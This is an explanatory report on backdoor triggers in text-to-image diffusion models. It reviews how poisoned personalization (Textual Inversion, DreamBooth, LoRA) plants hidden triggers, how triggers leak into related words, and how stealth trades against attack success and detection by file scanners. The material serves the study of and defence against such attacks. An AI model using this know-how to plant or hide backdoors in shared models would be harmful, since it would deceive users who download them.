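# How noticeable backdoor triggers are in text-to-image diffusion models, and what stealth costs in attack success

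## What is a hidden trigger in a personalized image generator?

A text-to-image model draws a picture from a written description, called the prompt. A backdoor in such a model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain word, phrase or character, called the trigger. What the model then draws is called the target. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, give the example of a model that draws a Chow Chow dog whenever the prompt contains "beautiful car", and otherwise draws what the user asked for. Most measurements of such backdoors come from versions 1.4 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download, alter and pass on.

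### From a prompt to a picture

The tokenizer splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. The prompt "a photo of a car" becomes five tokens, and both occurrences of "a" get the same number. Common words such as "car" have their own entries, but the tokenizer usually has to split an invented string into smaller pieces that are in the vocabulary. For example, "[V]" becomes "[", "V" and "]".

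Next the text encoder looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in later calculations. It then mixes these lists, so that the numbers at the position of "car" also reflect the words around it. The two occurrences of "a" start with the same embedding but end up with different ones. Liu and Zhang (2026) call the encoder's final lists contextualized embeddings in *TOKENSCANNER*, a paper on finding backdoors.

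The picture comes from a denoising network, which in Stable Diffusion 1.x has an architecture known as a U-Net. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, describe its training as two opposite processes. One adds random noise to a real picture, step by step, until nothing of the picture remains. The other trains the network to predict that noise, so that a computer can subtract it again. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, the latent code. If z₀ is the latent code of a training picture and ε the random noise, the noisy code at step t is

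z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the steps go on. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the following error small on average:

error = ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise and c denotes the contextualized embeddings of the caption. To draw a picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, and then decodes the latent code into pixels.

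The words steer this process through cross-attention. At every step, the network compares each region of the unfinished picture with every token of the prompt and passes the region information from the tokens that match best. To do this, it multiplies each token's contextualized embedding h by two tables of weights, W_K and W_V. The key, W_K·h, determines how well the token matches a region, and the value, W_V·h, is the information that the region receives. With an ordinary model and the prompt "a photo of a car", the regions where the car takes shape draw mostly on the token "car".

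### Personalization

A model trained on the public web can draw dogs in general but not a particular person's dog. Personalization adds a new subject by training on a few pictures of it, with a caption containing an identifier, the word or phrase that training ties to the subject. Researchers write the identifier as "[V]", as in "[V] dog". Personalization reduces the same error as the original training, but methods differ in which parameters they allow to change.

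Textual Inversion changes the fewest parameters. It adds one entry to the vocabulary and learns only that entry's embedding, leaving all other embeddings and the denoising network unchanged. In effect, it searches for a new "word" that makes the existing network draw the new subject.

DreamBooth instead uses tokens already in the vocabulary as the identifier. Training changes the weights of the denoising network until those tokens produce images of the new subject.

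LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a compact way of storing weight changes. Instead of a full new table of weights W, with m rows and n columns, a LoRA file holds two thin tables, B with m rows and r columns and A with r rows and n columns, where r is small. The adapted weights are

W′ = W + α · B · A

For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and r = 8, the full table has a million numbers and the two thin ones have 16,000 between them. The user sets the factor α, typically between 0 and 1, to control how strongly the add-on acts. The *Diffusers documentation*, which covers Hugging Face's widely used software library for these models, says that people commonly apply LoRA to the attention layers alone. Some LoRAs also alter the text encoder, or alter only the text encoder. The documentation also explains how to run DreamBooth with LoRA. The two can be used together because DreamBooth is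 a method for teaching the model a subject, while LoRA is a way to store the resulting changes to the weights.

Sites that host LoRAs list "trigger words" beside each file, meaning the identifiers that make the model generate the advertised subject. In this report, "trigger" means only a word that sets off a hidden behaviour.

### How the wrong pictures make a backdoor

The training error compares one set of noise with another, so training works as well with a false caption as with a true one. Huang and colleagues exploited this by keeping the caption "[V] dog" but replacing the dog pictures with pictures of a pink backpack. The trained model drew the backpack when the prompt contained "[V] dog", so the identifier had become a trigger. Like ordinary personalization, the attack needs only a few pictures and a short training run, and it can target one specific object. Specific targets matter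 to Huang and colleagues because a picture of a particular politician can do more harm than a picture of an unspecified person.

Huang and colleagues distinguish two families of backdoor by what training changes. A new-token backdoor ("nouveau-token") works like Textual Inversion. Training adds an embedding for the new token and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so a prompt without that token never uses the embedding. An existing-token backdoor ("legacy-token") works like DreamBooth and changes weights used for every prompt. It therefore has far more potential for leakage, meaning any effect of the backdoor on images whose prompts do not contain the full trigger.

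Besides personalization, attackers can plant a backdoor by retraining the model on hundreds of mismatched pairs, altering only the text encoder, or editing the weights directly without any pictures. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that runs nine attacks under common conditions, sorts backdoors by their targets. Some produce one fixed image whatever else the prompt contains. Others stamp a patch on the picture, add an object, replace an object (a cat where the user asked for a dog) or impose a style such as black and white. The benchmark classes the attacks of Huang and colleagues as object replacement.

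### Who is at risk

Hidden triggers threaten people who download models and add-ons made by strangers. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who fully controls the training, publishes the result on an open platform, and does not know what prompts its users will type. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of poisoned LoRAs, describes two aims that such an attacker may have. The first is to reach ordinary users with propaganda or advertising by tying the target to a common keyword. The second is to hide a forbidden function in a popular add-on and unlock it with a secret key. The trigger must therefore be a word that strangers are likely to type if the aim is propaganda or advertising, but one that nobody would type by chance if the aim is to hide a function.

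Backdoors usually spread through shared LoRAs because these files are small (often between 2 and 200 megabytes, according to Chen and colleagues) and common. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (June 2026) reported that 7,111 of 10,000 image-generation models sampled from an outside site were LoRAs. Users choose them by preview pictures, titles and ratings. Platforms check the pictures and text uploaded with a LoRA, but Chen and colleagues found that platforms lack tools to examine the weights. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) reports that people who make personalized models mostly do not disclose their training pictures, which would reveal a mismatch at once. Users also merge several LoRAs and upload the mixture, so a backdoor can reach someone who never saw the original file.

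The number of poisoned files in circulation is much less clear. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), a study of how platforms could moderate illegal material, examined 13,224 LoRAs with detailed training records. Only 22 of them, about 0.2%, combined all the settings that the study associates with published backdoor methods. This is weak evidence either way, because some of those settings, such as a rare identifier, are normal in honest personalization, and the study had detailed records for fewer than a quarter of the LoRAs it collected.

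### The measures

Three rates describe how a backdoored model behaves. The first is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = images that show the target ÷ all images made from prompts with the trigger

Huang and colleagues generate 100 images per trigger and report the percentage that show the target. This counting is usually automated. Huang and colleagues use CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a text, to decide whether each image is closer to the object named in the prompt or to the target. Lin and colleagues tested one Textual Inversion backdoor on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured a success rate of 76.3% with a conventional image classifier and 88.7% with the language model GPT-4o, which answered questions about each picture. A difference of about 12 points between two papers may therefore come only from how they classify the images.

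The false trigger rate covers the opposite case, in which the target appears uninvited:

false trigger rate = prompts without the full trigger that produce the target ÷ all tested prompts without the full trigger

The false trigger rate depends on which prompts the testers choose. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a whole scene as the trigger, a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, and its test prompts leave out the cat, the chase, the butterfly or the yard. These near misses are a harder test than unrelated prompts, and a low rate on unrelated prompts is weak evidence of a low rate on near misses. The false trigger rate also doesn't count milder leakage, such as when a car takes on the target's texture without turning into the target.

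For ordinary use the relevant measure is clean-prompt accuracy:

clean-prompt accuracy = images that show what the prompt asked for ÷ all images made from ordinary prompts

An unaltered model does not always score 100%. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the original model drew a recognizable fridge in 94 of 100 attempts and a can in 96, so results should be compared with the original model's score. Lin and colleagues use a stricter test. They break a prompt such as "three black dogs" into separate questions (is there a dog, are there three, are they black?) and measure the share that GPT-4o answers with yes.

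Accuracy can stay high while the pictures change in look or variety. Researchers track such changes with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are, so lower values mean closer sets. FID depends on the reference set. Huang and colleagues use images from the unaltered model as the reference, and even a second batch from that model scored 17.95 for cars rather than zero.

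A detector's true positive rate is the share of backdoored items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. Detectors usually give each item a score and flag those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. The AUC, or area under the curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

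### Where a trigger can show itself

A trigger may be detectable in the text of the prompt, in the images or in the model file. A person who reads a prompt before using it may notice an odd string of characters. Input-level detection software judges whether a given prompt contains a trigger. It often examines the model's internal signals or the finished images, but it always needs a prompt to start from, so a model may pass on a thousand harmless prompts and still contain a backdoor.

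The user may see the target itself in the images, or may notice that ordinary prompts have begun to produce strange results. Inspectors can also examine the model file before anyone has typed a triggering prompt, which is called model-level detection. Liu and Zhang assume that the inspector has the weights of the LoRA, the base model and the tokenizer, but doesn't know the trigger or the target.

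A backdoor that is hidden in one of these places can be easy to detect in another. Rickrolling, an attack on the text encoder, uses as its trigger a character from another script that looks almost exactly like a Latin letter, so a reader is unlikely to spot it in the prompt. The variant that Lin and colleagues tested also stayed accurate on ordinary prompts, scoring 83.4%, close to the 84.3% of their Textual Inversion backdoor. But once triggered, it preserved only 5.5% of the other details in the prompt, which an attentive user could well notice. And when Liu and Zhang built 120 LoRAs with the same variant, their file scanner flagged every one, with a false positive rate of about 11% on clean LoRAs. VillanDiffusion replaces the entire picture with one fixed image, which is easy for a user to see, yet the scanner missed it in 20% of files, more often than any of the other six kinds of backdoor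 that Liu and Zhang tested.

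## What happens when part of the trigger appears in another prompt?

If a backdoor's trigger is "beautiful car", many harmless prompts will contain "beautiful" or "car", and a visible change in the resulting pictures could expose the backdoor. Huang and colleagues (online 2023; AAAI proceedings, March 2024) looked for such changes by comparing pictures from prompts that contained the whole trigger, one of its words or none of its words. They tested three triggers with Textual Inversion and three with DreamBooth. They also counted how often ordinary prompts still produced the right object, using ten poisoned models for each method.

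Both methods started from the same tokenizer, text encoder, image decoder and denoising network, so any difference between them is not due to the base model. Huang and colleagues generated every sample image from the prompt "a photo of a … on a road", changing only the words in the gap. Below, "[V] car" stands for "a photo of a [V] car on a road".

### An invented word as the trigger

Textual Inversion cannot redefine a token already in the vocabulary, so a one-word trigger has to be an invented string. Huang and colleagues trained the string "[V]" to represent a particular can. The model then drew that can for both "[V]" and "[V] can", and still drew ordinary cans and cars for "can" and "car". For "[V] car", it drew a car with a texture similar to the can's. They concluded that a one-word trigger works but "may be noticed when combined with other words".

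The prompt "[V] car" contains the whole trigger, so an attack success rate would count this picture as a failure. The picture also gives viewers a clue to the backdoor, since the can's surface appears on an unrelated object. This happens because the new embedding carries the can's look into any phrase that contains it.

Such a picture does not prove bad intent. The string "[V]" had no earlier meaning, so linking it to a can required no false caption. An honest user who personalized a model with pictures of a can they liked should get the same odd cars. Few users would see one, because they would have to know the string already, for instance because the uploader advertised it as the identifier of some harmless subject.

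### Two-word triggers with Textual Inversion

A two-word trigger can combine new and existing tokens in four ways. Huang and colleagues excluded two new tokens, reasoning that they would behave like a single new one. They also excluded an existing word followed by a new token, such as "dog [V]", which they considered a strange way to name an object. The remaining combinations were a new token followed by an existing word, and two existing words.

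For the first kind, the researchers trained the model to generate a specific can from the prompt "[V] dog". The full phrase produced that can, while "dog" and "can" still produced ordinary dogs and cans. The prompt "[V] can" did not produce the target can, although it had in the one-word experiment.

For the second kind, Huang and colleagues trained the model to draw a dog when prompted with "beautiful car". The full phrase produced the dog, and they judged that "beautiful", "car" and "dog" all kept their usual meanings. At one point their text instead says that "beautiful dog" was trained to produce a car. This looks like a slip, because the figure's caption and the next sentence both give "beautiful car" as the trigger, and the sentence gives a dog as the target. In a similar example in an appendix, "beautiful teapot" produces a vase and "teapot" still produces a teapot.

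The separate words still behave normally because training stores the whole phrase as one new vocabulary entry, even if both words already have their own entries. The prompt "[V] can" doesn't contain the whole phrase, so the tokenizer splits "[V]" into its usual pieces and the learned embedding is not used. "A beautiful red car" should also produce a car, because "red" interrupts the phrase, but Huang and colleagues did not show such a prompt.

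The evidence about "beautiful" is weak because the test prompt, "a photo of a beautiful on a road", is ungrammatical and has no obvious correct picture. A prompt such as "beautiful house" would have been more informative, since a viewer could have checked whether the house looked normal. Even so, the way the method stores the phrase gives good reason to expect that the house would look normal.

Huang and colleagues preferred two-word triggers to a single invented word. They also preferred "beautiful car" to "[V] dog" because it contains no special characters that a reader might notice.

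### The same test with DreamBooth

All three DreamBooth experiments targeted a particular dog, and the full trigger produced an image of that dog only some of the time. The effects on other prompts depended on the trigger.

When the trigger was "[V]", Huang and colleagues found that the prompts "[V] dog", "dog" and "[V] car" were basically unaffected. The result for "[V] dog" is surprising because that phrase should produce the new dog in ordinary DreamBooth use. Pairing "[V]" with an unrelated noun also had less visible effect with DreamBooth than with Textual Inversion, the opposite of what the rest of the study would suggest.

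When the trigger was "[V] car", the model associated the dog mostly with "[V]", so "[V]" alone could have much of the full trigger's effect. Huang and colleagues judged that images for "car" and "dog" still looked normal, and described the phrase as an unstable trigger.

When the trigger was "beautiful car", prompts containing only one of the two words also produced changed pictures. Huang and colleagues rejected this trigger because a user could notice the damage without typing the full phrase. The finding for "car" is more important, since people who want pictures of cars type that word all the time. The finding for "beautiful" is harder to interpret because it is based on the prompt "beautiful dog", and the target was also a dog, so either word could have caused any resemblance to the target. Huang and colleagues also showed pictures for "dog" alone but did not comment on them.

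Huang and colleagues tested the same trigger differently with each method. They showed pictures for "beautiful" without a noun for Textual Inversion, and with the noun for the target for DreamBooth. The pictures are therefore stronger evidence of a difference between the methods for "car", which both tests included, than for "beautiful".

### Counting errors on ordinary prompts

To measure how often something goes wrong, Huang and colleagues paired each of two triggers, "[V] car" and "[V] fridge", with each of five targets (a backpack, a bowl, a can, a clock and a dog), making ten poisoned models per method. Each model drew 100 images for each of six objects, excluding its own target, from plain prompts such as "a photo of backpack". CLIP then classified the resulting 6,000 images per method.

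The table gives the average clean-prompt accuracy for each object, followed by the average FID relative to images from the original model.

| Object in the prompt | Original model | Textual Inversion backdoors | DreamBooth backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 98%, FID 10.6 | 99%, FID 10.2 | 9%, FID 82.3 |
| Bowl | 100%, FID 7.2 | 99%, FID 7.6 | 21%, FID 77.2 |
| Can | 96%, FID 16.2 | 99%, FID 16.8 | 42%, FID 79.7 |
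| Clock | 100%, FID 6.0 | 100%, FID 5.8 | 41%, FID 66.5 |
| Dog | 100%, FID 8.9 | 100%, FID 8.6 | 43%, FID 74.8 |
| Car | 100%, FID 18.0 | 99%, FID 17.2 | 21%, FID 85.0 |
| Fridge | 94%, FID 6.7 | 99%, FID 6.9 | 6%, FID 95.0 |

The Textual Inversion models did as well as the original. This was expected, because none of the prompts contained the new token and the rest of the model had not changed. The poisoned models even drew recognizable fridges more often than the original did, but the backdoor can hardly have caused that. Chance or a quirk of the classification is a more likely explanation. Huang and colleagues later extended the test to 17 kinds of object and again found almost no difference. Lin and colleagues measured 84.3% for their own Textual Inversion backdoor, but this does not contradict those results, because it comes from their stricter test of each picture's details.

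The DreamBooth models had largely lost the ability to draw ordinary objects. Accuracy averaged 26% across all 60 combinations of model and object. Only three combinations scored above 80%, and 23 scored 5% or less. Some objects that stayed recognizable also changed in appearance. The model that had learned to draw a bowl for "[V] fridge" still drew recognizable dogs in 82% of attempts, but the FID for those images was 29.5, compared with 8.9 for the original model.

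A user of such a model could notice that something was wrong without typing any part of the trigger. The model that had learned to generate a dog for "[V] fridge" produced no recognizable backpack, bowl or can in 300 attempts.

Huang and colleagues do not report what the wrong images showed. A request for a bowl that produced the target dog would be a false trigger, while a shapeless blur would mean the training had damaged the model. Both lower accuracy, so these counts do not provide a false trigger rate. They also leave out two effects seen in the sample pictures. No counted prompt combined "[V]" with another noun, so the counts do not measure how often a texture spreads to the wrong object, and no counted model had "beautiful car" as its trigger.

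### Does the trigger's own noun suffer more?

The damage from DreamBooth was so widespread that it could hide a more specific effect on the words of the trigger. The next table breaks the results down by model to check for such an effect. The last column averages the four objects that are neither the target nor part of either trigger.

| Trigger and target (DreamBooth) | "car" | "fridge" | Four other objects |
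|---|---|---|---|
| "[V] car", backpack | 24% | 10% | 78% |
| "[V] car", bowl | 1% | 11% | 46% |
| "[V] car", can | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| "[V] car", clock | 12% | 0% | 25% |
| "[V] car", dog | 15% | 40% | 18% |
| "[V] fridge", backpack | 63% | 1% | 44% |
| "[V] fridge", bowl | 58% | 2% | 59% |
| "[V] fridge", can | 18% | 0% | 5% |
| "[V] fridge", clock | 26% | 0% | 41% |
| "[V] fridge", dog | 1% | 0% | 1% |

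It is fairer to compare the same object and target under the two triggers. With a backpack as the target, accuracy for "car" was 24% when the trigger contained "car" and 63% when it contained "fridge". Comparing objects within one row would be misleading, because fridges did badly almost everywhere, even when the trigger was "[V] car".

In seven of the ten pairs, accuracy for the noun was lower when it was part of the trigger. In two pairs both scores were zero, and in one accuracy was higher with the noun in the trigger. On average, accuracy for "car" was 10% when "car" was in the trigger and 33% when it was not. For "fridge" the averages were below 1% and 12%. Including a noun in the trigger therefore seems to reduce its accuracy further, though most of the loss also occurred without the noun in the trigger.

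The target made a large difference too. The two models with a can as the target generated the right object in only 4% of attempts, compared with 49% for the two with a backpack. Huang and colleagues report only one model for each combination of trigger and target, so it is unclear whether cans generally cause more damage or those two training runs happened to go badly.

### Where the pictures and the counts disagree

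After DreamBooth was used to teach a model to associate "[V] car" with a dog, only 15 of 100 images made from the word "car" were recognizable as cars. This count contradicts what Huang and colleagues concluded from sample pictures for the same trigger and kind of target, which was that the training had left the word "car" unharmed.

Luck is an unlikely explanation. If each image had a 15% chance of showing a car, all three sample pictures would show cars only about once in 300 tries. The wording of the prompts may matter more, because the sample prompt ended with "on a road", which could itself steer a damaged model towards cars, while the prompt used for the count was only "a photo of car". The pictures and the counts may also come from separate training runs. The count deserves more weight because it covers 100 images and does not depend on which ones the researchers chose to show.

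This disagreement is a reason to be cautious about the other judgements based on sample pictures, including the one about can-textured cars. Huang and colleagues did not measure how closely the car resembled the can or how many cars had the texture, and they did not ask users whether the pictures looked odd. They also changed the target between experiments, so the comparison between "[V]" and "beautiful car" is partly between a can and a dog. Their statement that people may notice the texture is plausible, but it is the opinion of researchers who knew what to look for. They acknowledge that their observations may not cover all scenarios.

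### DreamBooth's safeguard against forgetting

The way Huang and colleagues ran DreamBooth may explain the DreamBooth models' poor results better than the backdoor does. Hugging Face's guide, *DreamBooth fine-tuning example*, warns that the method is "very sensitive to hyperparameters and easy to overfit". Hyperparameters are the settings of a training run, such as its length. An overfitted model reproduces its few training pictures too closely and becomes worse at everything else.

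DreamBooth has a safeguard against this, known as prior preservation. While the model learns the new subject, it also practises on ordinary pictures of the same class with an ordinary caption. For an honest model of someone's dog, training then minimizes

total error = error on "[V] dog" with the new pictures + λ · error on "dog" with ordinary dog pictures

Both errors are the usual noise-prediction error, and λ sets how much the ordinary pictures count. In the example command in Hugging Face's later guide, *DreamBooth*, λ is 1. According to Hugging Face's instructions for the training program, the ordinary pictures are used to avoid overfitting and "language drift", in which a general word such as "dog" gradually comes to mean the one dog in the training pictures. Huang and colleagues observed something similar for "car".

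Huang and colleagues probably did not use the safeguard, prior preservation. They do not mention it when describing their set-up, and refer only to Hugging Face's default settings. Prior preservation is off by default in the command-line version of the program. But the page with their code refers readers to a Hugging Face notebook, an interactive version whose defaults could differ.

Descriptions of DreamBooth differ on whether it trains the text encoder by default. *PersGuard* (2025), which uses backdoors to protect people's photographs from unwanted personalization, says the default is to train the text encoder together with the denoising network. Hugging Face's guide treats training the text encoder as an extra option, and Huang and colleagues say DreamBooth usually changes only the denoising network.

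Huang and colleagues compared their poisoned models with the original model, but not with a DreamBooth model trained with the same settings and truthful captions. That control would have helped more than a fuller description. The false captions would have explained little of the damage if the control had also drawn the right object in only about a quarter of attempts, but most of it if the control had scored 90%. Without that comparison, the results show that these DreamBooth models were easy to notice, but not that every existing-token backdoor must be. It is also uncertain how much the safeguard would have helped, since it rehearses only one class of object and the losses affected all seven.

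General forgetting is less likely to explain the additional damage to the trigger's own noun. The "[V] car" and "[V] fridge" models had the same training settings and the same five targets, so general forgetting should have affected both groups about equally. Instead, each noun usually did worse in the models whose trigger contained it.

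## Why does a trigger leak into related words?

The can's surface appearing on cars and the extra damage to a trigger's own noun have different causes. When training learns only an embedding, the target's look spreads during image generation because the model combines the embedding with the words around it. When training changes the model's weights, those changes affect every word whose embedding resembles the trigger's.

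### How a learned embedding affects the next noun

Textual Inversion searches for one list of numbers, v, that lets an otherwise unchanged model redraw three to five pictures of a subject. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, define the learned embedding as

v* = the v that minimizes the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(v))‖²

where c(v) denotes the contextualized embeddings of a caption such as "a photo of [V]" when v takes the place of "[V]". Only v can change, so every detail that helps the network redraw the pictures has to go into v. Gal and colleagues therefore expected the embedding to capture fine visual detail. Their sample images did reproduce features that written descriptions had missed, such as the colour pattern of a particular teapot.

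When a user types "[V] car", cross-attention gives each region of the picture a weighted average of what the tokens offer:

information for a region = a₁ · W_V·h₁ + a₂ · W_V·h₂ + …

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the contextualized embeddings of the tokens. The weights a₁, a₂ and so on add up to 1, and a token that matches the region better gets a larger weight. If the prompt is just "[V]", no other token describes an object, so the model draws the can. With "[V] car", to use invented figures, a region of the bodywork might take half its information from "car" and a third from "[V]". The text encoder has also already mixed the two words, so the region receives information about both a car and the can.

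This arithmetic alone does not explain why the result is a car with the can's surface rather than a can on wheels. Gal and colleagues report that their method may "struggle with learning precise shapes", which suggests a possible reason. The embedding may store colours and textures better than outlines, leaving the word "car" to determine the outline. This would fit the can-textured cars that Huang and colleagues saw, but neither group tested the explanation.

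For honest users, this blending is the purpose of the method. Gal and colleagues used it to work learned subjects into new products and to apply an artist's style to other scenes. For most of their pictures, they generated 16 candidates and chose the best, so the pictures show that blending is possible but not how often it happens.

They also found that embeddings far from those of ordinary words reproduced the subject in more detail than embeddings close to them, but followed the rest of the prompt less well. A user study with 1,200 responses found the same pattern. How much of the can appears on a car may therefore depend on how far training moved the embedding from those of ordinary words. Huang and colleagues did not vary this distance.

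### Why a phrase stored whole leaves its words alone

A trigger phrase such as "beautiful car" lets the target's look spread to fewer prompts, because training stores the phrase as a single vocabulary entry. According to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Tokenizers*, new tokens go at the end of the vocabulary, and the tokenizer treats them differently from ordinary entries, for example by not splitting them.

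The tokenizer searches the prompt for the exact string "beautiful car", replaces it with the new entry and splits the remaining text as usual. "Beautiful house" and "beautiful red car" should stay normal, since neither contains that string. "Lovely car" should also be safe, despite its similar meaning. Hugging Face's *Textual Inversion* guide likewise says that the prompt must include the special word.

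Matching by spelling can cause a different kind of leak. Hugging Face's *Tokenizers documentation* explains that an added token can, by default, match part of a longer word, as "ing" does in "tokenizing". In the forum thread *"Add_tokens" breaks words when encoding*, a user reports that adding "ryp" to a small language model's vocabulary made the tokenizer split "crypt", previously a single token, into three. Another user solved the problem with an option that restricts matches to whole words.

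Under the default setting, "beautiful cars", "beautiful carpet" and "beautiful cartoon" would all contain the trigger, so a person who asked for a beautiful carpet might get an image of a dog. Huang and colleagues tested no such prompts, and the documentation describes current software rather than the version they used, so it is uncertain whether this would have happened in their models.

Storing the phrase whole also doesn't change what its embedding does when the phrase appears in a prompt. In "beautiful car museum", the learned embedding is next to another noun, just as "[V]" is in "[V] car", so the museum could also take on the dog's look.

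### How changed weights affect similar words

DreamBooth and most LoRAs change weights that the model uses for every prompt. Liu and Zhang derived how repeated training on a trigger changes the cross-attention weight matrices W_K and W_V. Their derivation is for LoRAs, but similar reasoning applies to DreamBooth if ΔW is the difference between the new and old weights.

Training changes a table W to W + ΔW, so its output for a word with embedding h becomes W·h + ΔW·h. The second term is how much training changed the output for that word. Liu and Zhang estimate it in five steps.

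1. The trigger's contextualized embedding differs slightly from caption to caption. In caption i it is h̄ + e_i, where h̄ is the part common to all captions and e_i is the variation caused by the other words.

2. For each caption, training calculates δ_i, a list of numbers that describes how the error would change if the table's output changed. The matching correction to the table is −η · δ_i · (h̄ + e_i)ᵀ. The learning rate η is a small number that sets the size of each correction. The raised T means that a column of numbers multiplies a row, which gives a full table.

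3. Over n captions that contain the trigger, the corrections add up to

ΔW ≈ −η · (Σδ_i) · h̄ᵀ − η · Σ(δ_i · e_iᵀ)

4. The variations e_i come from different contexts. If they are small or largely cancel out, the second term is negligible, which leaves

ΔW ≈ −η · (Σδ_i) · h̄ᵀ

5. The effect on any word w is then

ΔW·h(w) ≈ −η · (Σδ_i) · (h̄ᵀ·h(w))

The last factor, h̄ᵀ·h(w), is the dot product of the trigger's embedding and the word's, which measures how much they overlap. Everything before it is the same for all words, so a word similar to the trigger is pushed towards the target in the same direction as the trigger, but less strongly.

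The numbers in this example are invented, and each embedding has two entries, while a real one has hundreds. The trigger is "car", with h̄ = (2, 1), and the common push −η · Σδ_i is (0.2, −0.4).

| Word | Embedding (invented) | Overlap with the trigger | Change in the output | Strength relative to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "car" (trigger) | (2, 1) | 5 | (1.0, −2.0) | 100% |
| "cars" | (2, 0.5) | 4.5 | (0.9, −1.8) | 90% |
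| "truck" | (0.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | (0.5, −1.0) | 50% |
| "teaspoon" | (−0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | (0.1, −0.2) | 10% |

These percentages measure the strength of the push toward the target, not the chance of seeing it. The later layers of the network do not respond in proportion to that push, so a 90% push might produce the target every time, while a 50% push might only alter a texture or have no visible effect.

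The derivation suggests why nouns usually did worse when they were part of the trigger. Every training caption for "[V] car" contains "car", so corrections accumulate for that word as well as for "[V]". The same would happen with any other word that recurs in the captions. If they all began with "a photo of", the target could become linked to those words too. Huang and colleagues' plain test prompts also began with "a photo of", so such a link could have contributed to the damage to all seven objects, but their results cannot separate this effect from overfitting.

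The derivation implies that, if corrections add up, a trigger that appears in more of the training captions should stand out more. Liu and Zhang tested this by varying the share of captions that contained the trigger, using one example of each attack, and ranking the whole vocabulary by the strength of each token's response. As the share rose, the trigger generally moved towards the top of the ranking.

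The formula is still an approximation because it ignores the other words in the captions and treats ΔW as a simple sum, although LoRA training adjusts two thin tables. Liu and Zhang give no comparable derivation for LoRAs that alter the text encoder. They only expect the trigger's embedding to shift more than those of unrelated words.

The derivation also applies to training a model on a harmless word. In some of the backdoored LoRAs that Liu and Zhang tested, the harmless word that identifies the advertised subject also produced a strong response. This kind of leakage is therefore a side effect of teaching a model any word by repetition.

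### Evidence that neighbouring words fire

Liu and Zhang found that the highest-ranked tokens in backdoored LoRAs were triggers, pieces of triggers, or neighbours of triggers. Neighbours are tokens whose embeddings lie close to the trigger's, and they often resemble it in meaning, spelling or grammatical form. Liu and Zhang note, for example, that a backdoor on "fashion" may also raise the score of "fashionable".

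A high score shows only that the weights respond strongly to a token, so Liu and Zhang also generated images with the candidates. They report that most of the trigger fragments and neighbours could produce the backdoor behaviour. This is direct evidence that words other than the trigger can activate the backdoor. However, they don't report how many neighbours they tried or how often each one worked, so their finding doesn't show how likely a user is to come across such a word.

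The trigger "pass=9071", a secret key of the kind that Chen and colleagues studied, had the widest spread. Liu and Zhang tested it on Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, two image models with a different architecture from Stable Diffusion 1.x, and found raised scores for more than 900 neighbouring tokens. They do not report that all of these tokens produced the target, so the number measures how far the weights' response spread, not how many words worked as triggers.

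This attack edits the weights of an existing LoRA directly, so the sum over captions does not explain how the change arose. But the edited table still acts on every word through its embedding, so similar words can receive similar pushes. The attack caused no such difficulty for the scanner when the key was the short string "sks".

The difference may arise because a tokenizer has to build "pass=9071" from common pieces. In *DreamBooth*, which introduced personalization by weight changes, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) warned about identifiers such as "xxy5syt00". A tokenizer may split such a string into single characters, for which the image model already has strong associations. Liu and Zhang do not test this explanation.

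### False triggers and similarity

*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* measured how often prompts that nearly matched its trigger scene, a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, produced the target. The attack changes the same two tables, W_K and W_V. The researchers tested 100 prompts for each kind of near match on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor, SDXL. They used CLIP to measure each kind's average similarity to the full trigger, where 1 means identical.

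| Prompt | SD 1.5: similarity | SD 1.5: false trigger rate | SDXL: similarity | SDXL: false trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action missing | 0.76 | 14.5% | 0.93 | 13.4% |
| Scene missing | 0.73 | 17.8% | 0.92 | 30.0% |
| Object missing (butterfly) | 0.72 | 3.0% | 0.89 | 0.0% |
| Two elements missing | 0.72 | 0.0% | 0.89 | 2.0% |
| Related scene | 0.68 | 6.2% | 0.91 | 8.0% |
| Subject missing (cat) | 0.66 | 7.0% | 0.91 | 37.8% |
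| Three elements missing | 0.50 | 0.0% | 0.84 | 0.0% |
| Unrelated | 0.19 | 0.0% | 0.78 | 0.0% |

On both models, the prompts least similar to the trigger never activated the backdoor, and the prompts that activated it most often closely resembled the trigger. This fits the idea that a weight change affects a range of similar meanings. The researchers also give a mathematical reason. If the embeddings of two prompts differ by at most ε, their keys and values can differ by at most ε times the size of the weight table. The model therefore cannot treat two almost identical prompts very differently at this point in the network.

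Similarity still predicts individual rates poorly. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompts without the scene scored only 0.01 higher in similarity than prompts without the butterfly, yet they triggered the backdoor about six times as often. Which element is missing clearly matters on SDXL too, where the target appeared for 37.8% of the prompts without the cat and for none of those without the butterfly. The butterfly may be the most distinctive part of this scene, but a test of one scene cannot show whether objects generally matter more than subjects.

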